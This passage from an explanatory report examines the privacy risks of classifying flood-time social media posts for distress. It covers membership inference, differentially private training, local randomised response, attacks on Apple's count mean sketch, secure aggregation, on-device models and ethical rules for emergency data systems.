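They also tested a classifier that separated posts on Reddit's depression forum from posts on its other health forums. The attack had an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.606 to 0.652 for the existing method. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

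How much an attacker learns from the 19% result depends on what share of the texts they try were in the training set. If half were, 79% of the attacker's positive results would be right, compared with 30% if only one in ten was. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes this one of its main objections to research on these attacks. None of the 13 attacks it reviewed was both reliable and practical to run against a well-trained, competitive model, and it concludes that defences such as differential privacy may reduce accuracy more than the threat justifies.

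Their conclusion applies less well to the health office. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that attacks often fail on large models trained on huge collections of web text, but fine-tuning trains repeatedly on a much smaller data set, which leaves a stronger trace. Jebreel and colleagues also accept that being in a mental health data set can itself be sensitive.

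### When the risk matters

If the office trained only on posts from people who later sought counselling, a neighbour who discovered that the baker's post was in the training data would learn that the baker had sought help. The neighbour would learn almost nothing if the office had trained on every public post from the region. Clinical labels add another risk, because an attacker can test the post with each possible label and may learn that a counsellor marked it "suicide risk". If the baker has deleted the post, someone with an old screenshot could use the model to check that the screenshot was genuine.

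All these tests require access to the model. Outsiders can't query it while it stays on the office's server and they see only noisy totals. Once the office shares the model, it can't limit how many texts people run through it or recall every copy.

Hughes and colleagues found that adding a little noise to the classifier's output lowered the attack's AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. As with the district totals, the office would have to draw the noise once for each text and reuse it. It couldn't add this protection to a model that others run themselves. Removing unusual posts before training is less promising, because the researchers found no significant evidence that the vulnerable texts were unusual.

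### How private training works

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, applies the ε limit to a trained model instead of a published total. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, set out the procedure, which repeats these steps many times:

1. **Draw a random batch.** The software picks some of the training examples.
2. **Compute each example's gradient.** A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. A post that surprises the model usually has a large gradient.
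3. **Clip it.** If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks it to C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C and divides by the batch size. It then adjusts the model slightly in the resulting direction.
5. **Track the budget.** Every round uses up some privacy. Accounting software works out the running total, which grows more slowly because each example sits out most rounds.

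In symbols, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B is the batch size and σ sets the amount of noise, each round uses

ḡ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

Clipping limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides its remaining influence. Both make learning harder. In a large test described below, private training used batches 16 times larger than those in ordinary training and about 5.3 times as much computation.

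Models with the same ε can also leak different amounts of private information in practice. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same starting point, on the same data and with the same guarantee, behaved very differently depending on their training settings. An office should therefore test a model with privacy attacks before sharing it, as well as calculating ε.

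### Protecting the account instead of the post

The basic procedure protects one example at a time, here a single post. As with counts of posts, this gives the least protection to the people who post most. The baker's posts may also repeat details, such as the bakery and the father who asks for his wife, which gives the model several chances to learn them. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting everything from one user wherever possible. The office could do this by computing one gradient from all of an account's posts and clipping that gradient.

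For privacy purposes, this shrinks the data set to 12,000 units, however many posts people wrote. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, private fine-tuning of large language models typically needs at least a five-figure number of units, so the accounts from the whole flood would barely be enough. Counsellors would have to label posts from almost every account, and the office would have to keep text that it had planned to delete each night.

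### The suicide-risk study of 2022

Sawhney, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *How Much User Context Do We Need?*, asked whether a formal guarantee could justify using more data about each person. They used two existing data sets:

- **Twitter.** The set had 2.3 million tweets from 32,558 users. Annotators had labelled 34,306 of the tweets and found suicidal intent in 3,984.
- **Reddit.** Psychiatrists had assessed the suicide risk of 500 users from their 9,127 posts.

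The differential privacy guarantee protected individual training examples, each of which could include a person's earlier posts. In this data, that is nearly the same as protecting whole accounts, because each Reddit user supplied one example and Twitter users supplied 1.05 on average.

The researchers compared models that read only the latest tweet with models that also read the author's history, then attacked both with membership inference. Leakage in the table is the share of training examples the attacker recognised minus the share of other examples the attacker mistook for training examples. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

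| What the model read | Privacy | F1 | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest tweet | None | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Latest tweet | ε ≈ 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Latest tweet | ε ≈ 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Tweet and history | None | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Tweet and history | ε ≈ 2.6 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Tweet and history | ε ≈ 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

Adding the history doubled the leakage when the model was trained without differential privacy. When trained with differential privacy, the model that read the history leaked less than the ordinary single-tweet model and was also more accurate. On Reddit, the trade-off was similar for ε values between 1.4 and 10.1, though the benefit of a longer history levelled off sooner. Sawhney and colleagues therefore argue that using more data with a strict privacy guarantee can serve users better than using less data without one, and that limiting data, as the GDPR requires, doesn't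 prevent leakage on its own.

The results support their argument about the trained model, but the guarantee doesn't cover the years of posts that someone has to collect and store. A thief who copies those posts gets everything that DP-SGD was meant to hide. The classifier would also need each person's history when it runs, so in the flood, the office would have to download the baker's old posts to interpret one sentence about the water.

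The low leakage figures should also be read cautiously. A guarantee of ε = 0.6 alone would allow leakage of up to about 0.29, and ε = 2.6 would allow up to about 0.86. The measured figures are much lower because the attack was weaker than the worst case. Hughes and colleagues have since shown that an attack can perform poorly on average but still work well on borderline posts, which are common in suicide-risk data.

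### What newer work has changed

In 2022 the researchers had to add more of each person's posts to recover lost accuracy. Builders can now start from much stronger language models, which need fewer private examples to learn an ordinary classification task. There are also more ways to train privately. *DP-SelFT* (2026) applies the noisy updates only to selected parts of a model, and *FedMentor* (2025) fine-tunes a model across separate holders of mental health data, an approach related to training across phones. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest model with public weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its developers detected no memorisation, but it still performed worse than models trained without differential privacy.

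The office could also release synthetic posts instead of a model. It would fine-tune a text-generating model with differential privacy, use it to write synthetic flood posts, and then withhold or delete the model. Anyone could read the synthetic posts, correct their labels or train a classifier on them without using more of the privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic text isn't private by itself, because a model trained without differential privacy may copy real posts into it.

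How well this works depends on the task. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), classifiers trained on private synthetic autopsy reports identified the cause of death with an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.87 at ε = 1, compared with 0.89 for those trained on real reports. The loss was much larger in *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), which used 5,102 social media posts by patients about the side effects of drugs. These posts are closer to the flood data than autopsy reports are. One classifier scored 78.6 out of 100 when trained on the real posts. When trained on synthetic posts, its best scores were 66.8 without differential privacy, 56.8 at ε = 4 and 42.2 at ε = 0.5. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 41.8.

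Sun and colleagues also estimated that 9.5% of those posts already appeared in a collection of web text similar to the one used to train the underlying model. Differential privacy in fine-tuning doesn't protect posts that were already in the model's earlier training data. The baker's post could have been in that data too, since it was public.

In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn new facts from differentially private synthetic text. They invented a world of creatures and wrote roughly 200,000 documents describing them, with each tested fact in about 200. A model trained on synthetic versions made without differential privacy answered 92.5% of questions correctly. When the synthetic text was made with differential privacy at ε = 10, the score fell to 3.86%, although the text still resembled the originals in style. Training directly on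 the original documents with differential privacy did little better, so generating synthetic text wasn't the main problem.

A distress classifier depends more on tone than on facts, so it should lose less than this. But it may need to learn that a local nickname refers to a flooded estate, or that a dialect phrase means someone is trapped, and a few posts probably wouldn't be enough to teach it. Methods are still improving, and in one test *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) came close to the result of training on real data at ε = 1.

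### Why rare messages lose the most

Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping affects rare words most, because the model predicts them poorly and they produce large gradients. Clipping can also affect whole groups of people. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that private training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups, including in sentiment analysis of tweets. Later studies found unequal losses in accuracy even when groups were of similar size. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that privately trained models have significantly larger error on rare, atypical examples than they do overall.

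Demelius and colleagues trained models on data such as incomes, bar exam results and photographs of faces, and found that the effect varied with the data set and the measure of performance. Tuning the settings specifically for private training sometimes helped but didn't reliably remove the gap, and the tuning itself can leak information. But private training has one benefit for vulnerable groups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) finds that stronger privacy narrows the differences between groups in how much a model leaks about them.

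In a flood, the rare examples may be the most urgent ones. On Sawhney and colleagues' Twitter data, a model that used tweet history detected 71% of suicidal tweets without differential privacy and 61% with it at ε = 0.74. A simpler model that used only one tweet detected 59% without differential privacy. When the researchers made suicidal tweets rarer in the training data, the share detected fell faster under stricter privacy budgets. About 12% of their labelled tweets were suicidal, far more than one would expect among ordinary posts.

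If 100 of the 12,000 accounts in the flood each post an urgent message on one day and the same percentages apply, the private model would miss 39 of those messages instead of 29. The ten extra misses would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a builder who checked only that figure wouldn't notice them. The office has to measure separately how many urgent messages the classifier finds, both overall and in each language or dialect with enough examples.

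Copying the few urgent examples several times is a common way to give them more weight in training, but Hughes and colleagues found that it made the attack more successful. With four copies of each, the AUC on hard cases reached as high as 0.955. Using paraphrases instead lowered the attack's success and still improved accuracy. In private training, all copies and paraphrases of one person's post have to count as that person's data, so that the clipping limit applies to them together.

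The office could also lower the score at which the classifier raises an alarm, and choose the new threshold using invented messages to avoid any further loss of privacy. That would find more urgent posts but also cause more false alarms. For rescue, it would be safer not to depend on the private model at all. The office could instead search for phrases such as "trapped" and "out of insulin" and have a person read the matches, which requires no training posts.

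### Using a general model or a locked environment

The simplest way to keep the baker's post out of a training set is to use a general language model without training it further. The model can classify posts from a written instruction, and the office can put invented examples in the instruction instead of real ones. Liu and colleagues report that modern models nearly solve several standard classification tests without further training, including one on whether film reviews are positive. Film reviews are easier to classify than a frightened person's understatement, so the office would still need to check the model on a few hundred labelled posts, including some in local dialect and some that ask for help indirectly. It can delete these posts after the check.

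If the general model misses too much, the office could fine-tune one without DP-SGD and keep both the posts and the model in a locked research environment. Approved staff would work on a controlled server and could take out only checked results, such as accuracy figures and district totals. This avoids the accuracy loss of private training and keeps outsiders from querying the model. It doesn't protect people from a dishonest employee or a break-in, and the strict checks would slow the work.

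A locked environment is a reasonable choice for a classifier that only the health office will use, but it doesn't make the classifier safe to share. If another region later asked for it, the office would have to retrain it with DP-SGD, and by then the office should have deleted the posts needed for retraining.

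## Running the analysis on the user's own device

The safeguards described so far apply after the health office has collected the posts. On-device inference runs the classifier on the writer's own phone or computer, so the text doesn't have to be sent elsewhere for analysis. It can't protect a post that is already public, because outsiders can run their own classifiers on it. Its protection is limited to data that hasn't left the device, such as a draft, a private message or a label the classifier produced there.

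### What a phone can do before the baker posts

The baker's draft on day five contains "12 Mill Lane" and a phone number. Software on the phone could highlight both and warn that anyone will be able to see them. This doesn't require a language model, because phone numbers are easy to find and a list of local street names would catch most addresses. The baker should still be able to post with one tap, since a warning that delays a plea for rescue or frightens the baker into deleting it would do more harm than making those details public.

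The health office probably couldn't supply this warning itself. Phones normally prevent one app from reading what people type in another, so the warning would have to come from the social media app, the keyboard or the operating system.

If the classifier flags a draft, the phone could also show the user the number of a counselling line without alerting anyone else. *MindGuard* (2024) describes a mental health system that runs locally on phones, tablets and laptops. In a two-week trial with 20 people, it identified one participant who had been unaware of a problem, and standard questionnaires then confirmed mild depressive symptoms. One correct alert is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cases the system would miss or how often it would worry people needlessly. The system also used data on diet, sleep and time outdoors, which is far more intrusive than reading a draft. In a flood,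 the office could avoid these problems by showing the counselling number to everyone in the region, which requires no judgement about anybody's mood.

Finally, if the baker agrees, the phone could send the office a yes or no answer about the day's label that is deliberately wrong some of the time. The office could estimate a district total from many such answers without holding the baker's true label.

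### Who sees the text, the label and the total

People often confuse on-device inference with running the model on an emergency service's own computers or in protected cloud hardware. All three can keep text away from an ordinary cloud service, but they hide it from different people.

| Where the model runs | Who sees the text | Who sees the label | Who sees the district total |
|---|---|---|---|
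| The user's phone | The user, until they post it | The user, if the phone shows it | Nobody, unless phones send signals; then the office sees an estimate |
| The office's own computers | Staff with access | The same staff | The office, and anyone it tells |
| Protected cloud hardware | The user, but not the cloud operator if the protection holds | Nobody, if the protection holds | The office, with noise added |

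Running a model on the office's own computers keeps posts from an AI company and lets the analysis continue when the connection is poor. In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on a single laptop for teams that can't rely on the cloud. The models sorted 77,484 disaster tweets into ten categories without any further training. The best one, Qwen3, had an F1 score of 0.894 for reports of injured or dead people but only 0.394 for requests and urgent needs. Another model, Gemma2, found 82% of the urgent requests, but only 9% of the tweets it put in that category belonged there, so a control room would have to read about 11 flagged tweets to find each real request.

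Even simpler software can do part of the job. Jiang and Radenkovic (2026), in *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts*, trained a classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Running on a laptop, it sorted 82.8% of posts correctly into 11 categories. Always choosing "not humanitarian" would have been right about 59% of the time. The average F1 score, weighting every category equally, was 0.658, so it too did worse on some of the rarer categories.

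Molek and colleagues also had their models check whether each tweet included six kinds of detail that help rescuers, such as the place, the hazards and the number of people. Of 1,651 urgent requests, only 18 included four or more, according to reference answers from a larger model. Gemma 3 found 16 of the 18 while passing on 97 tweets. That would save a control room a lot of reading, but the tweets at the top of its list would reveal the most about their authors. The control room would not see the 410 requests that contained none of the details, including any from people too frightened to write more than "please help".

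Protected cloud hardware uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer's processor and memory that is meant to keep out even the computer's operator. Before a phone sends any text, it can require a cryptographic fingerprint of the software running inside and check that it matches published code, a process called attestation. Google describes a service of this kind, Private AI Compute, that runs only attested software and gives administrators no access to it.

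In *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), Lagzdin and Ramage describe how Google uses such hardware to analyse transcripts from the Recorder app on its Pixel phones:

1. Phones encrypt some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", and upload them with a list of permitted processing steps.
2. A key service, itself in sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to software that will carry out those steps.
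3. A language model inside the hardware sorts each transcript by topic.
4. The software adds up the topics, adds noise with ε = 1 per user and releases only the totals.

Google's developers can change the question they put to the model, for example to ask whether the user is frustrated. The same design could therefore produce a distress total for a district. Lagzdin and Ramage stress that the noise protects each user whatever the question. But someone who agreed to help improve a recording app hasn't obviously agreed to have their mood assessed, even if the developers see only totals.

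The hardware also gives weaker protection than the mathematics. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, acknowledge that researchers regularly find "side channels" and expect them to find more. These are indirect signs, such as timing or memory use, that can reveal what happens inside the sealed area. For public posts, sealed hardware would protect the labels from the cloud operator, but the operator could still read the posts on the platform.

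### Noisy answers from individual phones

In the flood calculations so far, the health office holds the true labels and adds noise before it publishes a total. Under local differential privacy, each phone adds the noise before it sends anything, so the office never has a true label to leak, sell or hand over to the police.

The simplest method is randomised response, which researchers first devised for surveys. Each day, the phone works out whether the classifier flagged its owner. It sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise, where

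p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, p is 73.1%. If the baker's phone sends "yes", the classifier may have flagged the baker, or the phone may have reversed a "no". Suppose all 480 accounts in an average district take part, one phone each, and the classifier has flagged 32 of them. About 23 of the 32 send "yes", and so do about 120 of the other 448, which makes 144 in all. The office knows how often phones reverse their answers, so it can correct for this:

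estimate = (number of "yes" answers − 480 × (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) ≈ 32

The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 21, so on any one day it would usually fall between −9 and 73. Keeping to the published map's privacy budget would limit ε to 0.1 a day, and each phone would then send its true answer only 52.5% of the time.

| Daily ε | Share of true answers | Standard deviation with 480 phones | Standard deviation if a server adds the noise | Phones needed to match the server |
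|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 219 | 14 | 115,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 21 | 1.4 | 106,000 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3 | 0.35 | 35,000 |

The last column shows how many phones it would take to estimate the share of distressed people as precisely as a trusted server could from 480 accounts. More phones are needed because randomised response adds noise on every phone, while a server adds it once, to the total. The errors from the phones partly cancel out, but they still accumulate. At small values of ε, matching a server that has n accounts takes roughly n²/2 phones. All 25 districts together would need about 2.9 million phones, in a region where 12,000 accounts posted.

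Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) explain in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that local methods require little trust but have provable limits on their usefulness, which a better formula wouldn't remove. These methods suit a large company with millions of phones much better than a regional health office. At ε = 1 a day, 12,000 phones could give a fair estimate for the whole region, with a standard deviation of about 105 accounts. But if only 5% of people gave permission, each district would have 24 phones, and the noise in its estimated share of distressed people would have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

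The method is also easy to manipulate. At ε = 0.1, the office has to magnify small differences in the number of "yes" answers, so one tampered phone that always sent "yes" would raise a district's estimate by about ten accounts.

### The attack on Apple's count mean sketch

Noise that protects one answer gives less protection when the same phone sends an answer every day. If someone's true answer stayed the same for nine days and their phone added noise at ε = 1 each time, an observer who took the most common of the nine answers would be correct about 93% of the time.

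*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) tested this weakness in a method that Apple had built into its phones and computers. Apple used the method, called a count mean sketch, to learn which emoji people typed and which websites they visited. The device converts an emoji into a row of 1,024 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position depends on the emoji. It then flips each digit with a small probability and sends the row to Apple. Apple used ε = 4 for emoji and ε = 8 for websites. Devices could send one report of each kind every day, with no limit on the total.

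The researchers sorted emoji into six groups by skin tone and calculated which group best explained all the reports from one person, rather than trying to recover individual emoji. For simulated users, this attack identified the most-used skin tone 29% of the time after a week of reports and 64% after 180 days, while guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. After 90 days, it made no mistakes on the 5% of users with the highest-confidence predictions. The researchers also applied Apple's method to emoji from real Twitter accounts, and the attack was right for more than half of those users.

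They then sorted news websites into five groups by political leaning. If a fifth of someone's visits were to news sites and most of these had the same leaning, the attack identified that leaning 91% of the time after 90 reports. For someone who read a wider range of news, the figure fell to 40%. People with more consistent habits were therefore easier to expose. Someone who was in despair every day during a flood would be similarly easy to expose.

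The attack works only if the attacker can tell which reports came from the same person. Apple, which had disputed earlier criticism of its ε values, says it discards user identifiers and IP addresses when reports arrive. If Apple does this, an attacker who later obtains the stored reports can't link them. Gadotti and colleagues reply that users have to trust Apple to do so, although local differential privacy is meant to make such trust unnecessary. The experiment shows that the noise alone was too weak to prevent an Apple user from being exposed, but not that anyone has exposed one.

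The researchers suggest several remedies, each with a drawback. A smaller ε or a cap on the number of reports makes the totals less accurate. A phone can also reuse its noisy answer until the true answer changes, which prevents anyone from averaging out the noise but may reveal the day of the change. Another option is to send reports through an intermediary that mixes them, as Apple and Google did to collect statistics from their COVID-19 exposure alerts. This protects people unless the intermediary and the recipient cooperate.

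Apple still uses noisy reports. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (Apple, 2025) describes how the company finds popular requests for Genmoji, emoji that users create by describing them. Apple checks randomly chosen phones for a particular phrase, and each phone sends either a true or a random reply. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can discover it. Only people who have agreed to share analytics take part, and they can turn this off in the settings (*Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, Apple, 2025). Apple's description of the Genmoji method gives no ε, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how much protection a person has after many replies.

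For longer texts, Apple writes synthetic emails and sends numerical summaries of them to phones. Each phone compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which is closest. The health office could do the same with invented flood messages, such as "we have no clean water" or "I'm too scared to sleep", without collecting anyone's own words. But a threshold of hundreds of people would hide small groups, as Meta's cut-offs did. If 30 people in a district had no clean water, their message would not appear in the results.

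### Adding answers that the office can't read

Secure aggregation lets a server compute a sum without seeing the individual numbers in it. Suppose the baker's phone holds a 1, meaning distressed, and Jo's phone holds a 0, meaning not distressed. The two phones agree on a secret random number, say 417. The baker's phone sends 1 + 417 = 418 and Jo's sends 0 − 417 = −417. The office can't work out either person's answer from one of these numbers alone, but adding the two gives 1, the correct total. With hundreds of phones, each phone shares secret numbers with others, and the secret numbers all cancel out in the sum.

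An exact total can still reveal one person's answer, because Jo can subtract her own and learn the baker's. The system therefore has to include many phones and add noise before anyone sees the result. It can be nearly as accurate as a trusted server because it adds noise to the total rather than to each answer. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation for a district would be about 14, compared with 219 if noise were added to each answer.

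Earlier versions of secure aggregation were poorly suited to floods because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova explain that this requirement limited how widely Google could use them. In the system they announced in May 2026, each phone sends a single encrypted message. Small committees of other phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise already added, but not any single answer. Google also runs the process inside sealed hardware, but a flaw in that hardware alone wouldn't expose individual answers because they are encrypted too. In a flood, the office would want to use committee phones outside the affected districts, since those phones are more likely to have power and a signal.

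Federated learning applies a similar idea to training. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's text and sends back only the changes to the model. A server averages the changes and returns an improved version. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that such systems now reach millions of devices, but that it remains difficult to check that the server applies the promised differential privacy. Checking matters because changes to a model can reveal something about the text that produced them.

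Ahmed, Muntakim and colleagues (2024), in *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts*, trained small neural networks across four phones and a tablet. Their best type of network assigned 66% of test posts to the right one of three levels of depression, about the same as when they trained it in one place. Its recall, the share of posts in a category that it finds, was 0.44 when trained across the devices and 0.48 when trained in one place. These recall figures appear to be averages across the three levels, so always choosing the same level would score 0.33. The network was therefore a poor detector either way. The researchers used existing Reddit posts instead of the phone owners' own, and left differential privacy for future work.

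### What the analysis costs a phone

Three studies measured how well phones run this kind of analysis. The models differ greatly in size, and only two of the studies analysed social media posts.

| Study | What the model assesses | Size | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Depression in Reddit posts | About 4–12 MB per upload | 0.003–0.073 seconds |
| Soyebo and colleagues | Stress, from wearables and self-reports | 0.33–1.33 GB | 0.4–3.2 seconds |
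| Zhang and colleagues | Stress, depression and suicide risk in Reddit posts | 2.33 GB | 5–13 seconds for a post |

The largest model, a language model with four billion parameters, is the closest to what the baker's phone would need. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it in *Menta* and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, where it used about 3 GB of memory. They compared its accuracy with published results for two even larger models also trained for mental health tasks.

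| Task | Menta, on a phone | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed or not | 82% | 80–82% |
| Depressed or not | 80% | 76–78% |
| Suicidal thoughts in a post | 60% | 68–72% |
| Any sign of suicide risk in a user's posts | 51% | 73–87% |

Menta matched the larger models on stress and depression but did much worse on suicide risk. In the bottom row's data set, about 78% of users showed some sign of risk, so a program that flagged everyone would have been more accurate than Menta. Menta's output shouldn't be used to conclude that a phone's owner is safe. All of these posts came from Reddit, and the researchers didn't test the model on people in a disaster.

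A delay of 5 to 13 seconds is acceptable for a private offer of help, but few people would wait that long for a warning before posting. Smaller language models are faster. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*, Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues (2026) tested a 0.33 GB model that answered in under half a second on Apple devices. It predicted stress scores from steps, sleep and mood ratings about as well as conventional methods did, but this doesn't show that it could interpret a frightened person's writing. Zhang and colleagues found that models with about one billion parameters and no special training on posts often failed to follow the instructions.

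The oldest phone in Ahmed and colleagues' test, a Samsung with 3 GB of memory, took at most 0.073 seconds to classify a post with their small networks, but it couldn't realistically run Menta, which needs 3 GB for itself. If only newer phones contributed to a district total, the map would underrepresent people who can't afford them.

Training uses much more power than classifying. On the same old Samsung, one round with the largest network took 60 milliamp-hours, or about 2.4% of what its worn battery could hold, so the full ten rounds would use roughly a quarter of a charge. Each phone also received about 15 MB and sent about 12 MB per round. That is too much to ask of people whose power is out, so any training should finish before the flood season or wait until afterwards. The two tests of language models did not measure battery use.

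Phones should also get the model in advance, because downloading Menta would take more than five hours at one megabit per second, a plausible speed on a crowded network. If the office learns on day two that a dialect phrase means "trapped", it could send a short list of new phrases instead of a new model. Phones without a signal would keep using the old list, so the office should record which version produced each answer. Jiang and Radenkovic suggest combining light classifiers with networks in which devices store messages and pass them on when a connection appears, but they leave this for future work.

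### A phone that judges its owner's mood

The main objection to on-device detection is that software assessing people's feelings would run on their own phones, where it could also read private messages, searches and drafts they decided not to send. A server that analyses public posts processes only what people chose to publish. The software might also record that a user was in despair at 2 a.m., and a controlling partner or a police officer with the unlocked phone could then find that record. Zhang and colleagues' proposed workflow monitors posts as the user browses and ends by saving a log, although they intend the system not to store personal data.

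Once millions of phones contain a classifier, an update could also change its purpose, making it look for something else or send its results somewhere new. A company could start by detecting despair and later add anger at the government, without persuading anyone to install a new app. Even when software keeps its results on the phone, its developers have a reason to collect some data. Android's SafetyCore service supports features that protect users from unwanted content, and Google promises that the content stays on the device. Gascón and Raykova explain that Google's engineers still need to know how often the classifiers are right, so Google plans to collect that information as anonymous totals. This is a careful approach, but it shows that analysis described as "on the device" can still involve sending some information elsewhere.

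Defenders can reply that such software could work like a spellchecker. It would stay off until the owner turned it on, show its result only to the owner, discard the label when the draft closed and report nothing. A warning about an address in the draft could easily meet these conditions, and it doesn't judge mood. Mood detection is harder to defend because the owner has to trust every future update, and someone with control over the phone could turn the feature on without the owner's real agreement.

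Outsiders can test some of these promises. To check that the software reports nothing, testers could set up two identical phones, write despairing drafts on one and ordinary drafts on the other, and compare what each sends over several weeks. Encryption would hide the content, but a consistent difference in the amount or timing of the traffic would be a warning sign. Including periods offline could reveal whether the software saves its reports for later. Published code helps only if testers can confirm that it matches the software on people's phones and repeat the check after every update.

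If phones send randomised answers, testers can check the noise too. If they run 1,000 test answers whose true values they know through the phones at ε = 1, about 70% to 76% of the answers sent should match the true values. A result of 98% would mean the phones were using an ε closer to 4. Testers should also leave a phone running to see whether it stops reporting when it reaches the promised limit.

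The objection can also be tested. A public record of what each version of the feature looks for, and who receives the results, would show whether its purpose had widened. Researchers could test whether the feature makes people censor themselves by giving it to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing how many messages each half abandons. The volunteers would have to count these messages themselves, because counting software would add to the monitoring being tested.

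## Choosing safeguards for a live system, including when one person needs help

On the first night of the invented flood, the control room needs addresses within minutes, while the health office can wait until morning for its district totals. A safeguard that suits one may be useless or dangerous for the other. For example, software that strips "12 Mill Lane" from the baker's post before anyone reads it hides the address from thieves, but also from a boat crew that needs it.

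### What emergency responders asked for

After the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr Valley, Gilga, Hochwarter and colleagues asked emergency organisations in Germany and Austria what they needed from social media and satellite data (*Legal and ethical considerations for demand-driven data collection and AI-based analysis*, 2025). Their five workshops and three surveys involved 104 people.

The responders wanted data within three hours of requesting it. Speed mattered most at the start, and accuracy became more important as the situation got clearer. They wanted to see the source and time of every item, and to be warned when a source stopped delivering. For large events, they preferred maps of "hot spots", places with unusually many relevant posts. A lack of posts could also be a warning sign, for example if a district had lost power.

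None of this requires names, but a district total isn't enough, because the responders also wanted to read individual posts, with the most relevant first and duplicates merged, and to filter them by keyword, time and area.

Gilga and colleagues also identified ethical limits. Someone could reuse the system to find damaged shops to loot, so they recommend rules on sharing and a log of who used the system and when. People might post more often to seem in greater need than their neighbours. Staff must always be able to overrule the software, and the public should have a way to opt out. Gilga and colleagues also want emergency services to explain that a post doesn't replace an emergency call. Otherwise, if a control room quietly answers some pleas, people could come to rely on a channel that nobody has promised to watch.

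The study is good evidence of what responders want, but it drew mainly on emergency services rather than on people who had needed rescue. Gilga and colleagues acknowledge that only realistic exercises and real operations can show whether the data improve the response.

### What the Slándáil project built into its software

Slándáil, an EU-funded project (2014 to 2017), tried to build ethical limits into a control room system. Police in Ireland and Northern Ireland, army reservists in Saxony and civil protection staff in Italy helped specify and test a prototype that analysed public text and images.

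Jackson, Aldrovandi and Hayes (2015) based some of the rules in *Ethical Framework for a Disaster Management Decision Support System* on the law of emergencies. International human rights law lets governments restrict certain rights in a crisis, but only if ordinary measures are not enough and the restriction is no broader than necessary and has an end date. Jackson and colleagues applied this reasoning to privacy. The need to save lives may justify showing a responder someone's name, but only until the emergency ends.

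They therefore proposed that access depend on a person's role and the phase of the disaster. The software would mask personal details from staff except during the response. Data would expire, and a journal would record every action. Jackson and colleagues call the journal a "double-edged sword" because people may decide differently when they know they are being recorded, but the record can also protect them from becoming scapegoats.

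They ruled out using the data for surveillance, partly because a loss of public trust could lead to deaths in the next disaster. They were less certain what responders should do if they found evidence of a crime. They also held that personal characteristics should not affect responders' decisions. Taken literally, that would stop a control room from giving priority to a person with diabetes who has no insulin. A workable rule would let staff consider a characteristic only when it changes how much danger the person is in.

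Slandail's *Final Publishable Summary Report* describes another feature, the Intrusion Index, which warns users when the system is collecting a large volume of identifying information. The user then decides what to do. In a flood, the warning would appear most often when many people were posting their addresses, which is also when the control room would have the best reason to read them. The index would be more useful on the health office's system, which should hardly ever collect an address.

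Hayes's later thesis, *An Analysis of Emerging Ethical and Human Rights Issues* (2018), examines how Slándáil could support or undermine life, privacy, justice, trust, and responsibility and accountability. Justice can suffer because better-off people use social media more, so sending help wherever the posts come from can take it away from those who post less. Hayes suggests weighing the posts against social and economic data. When software, analysts and commanders all contribute to a decision, it can also be hard to establish who is accountable for a mistake. Hayes concludes that emergency services should use such systems only when necessary. The thesis analyses what a prototype could do, so it can't show how often these harms would occur.

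### Why a rescue can't rely on differential privacy

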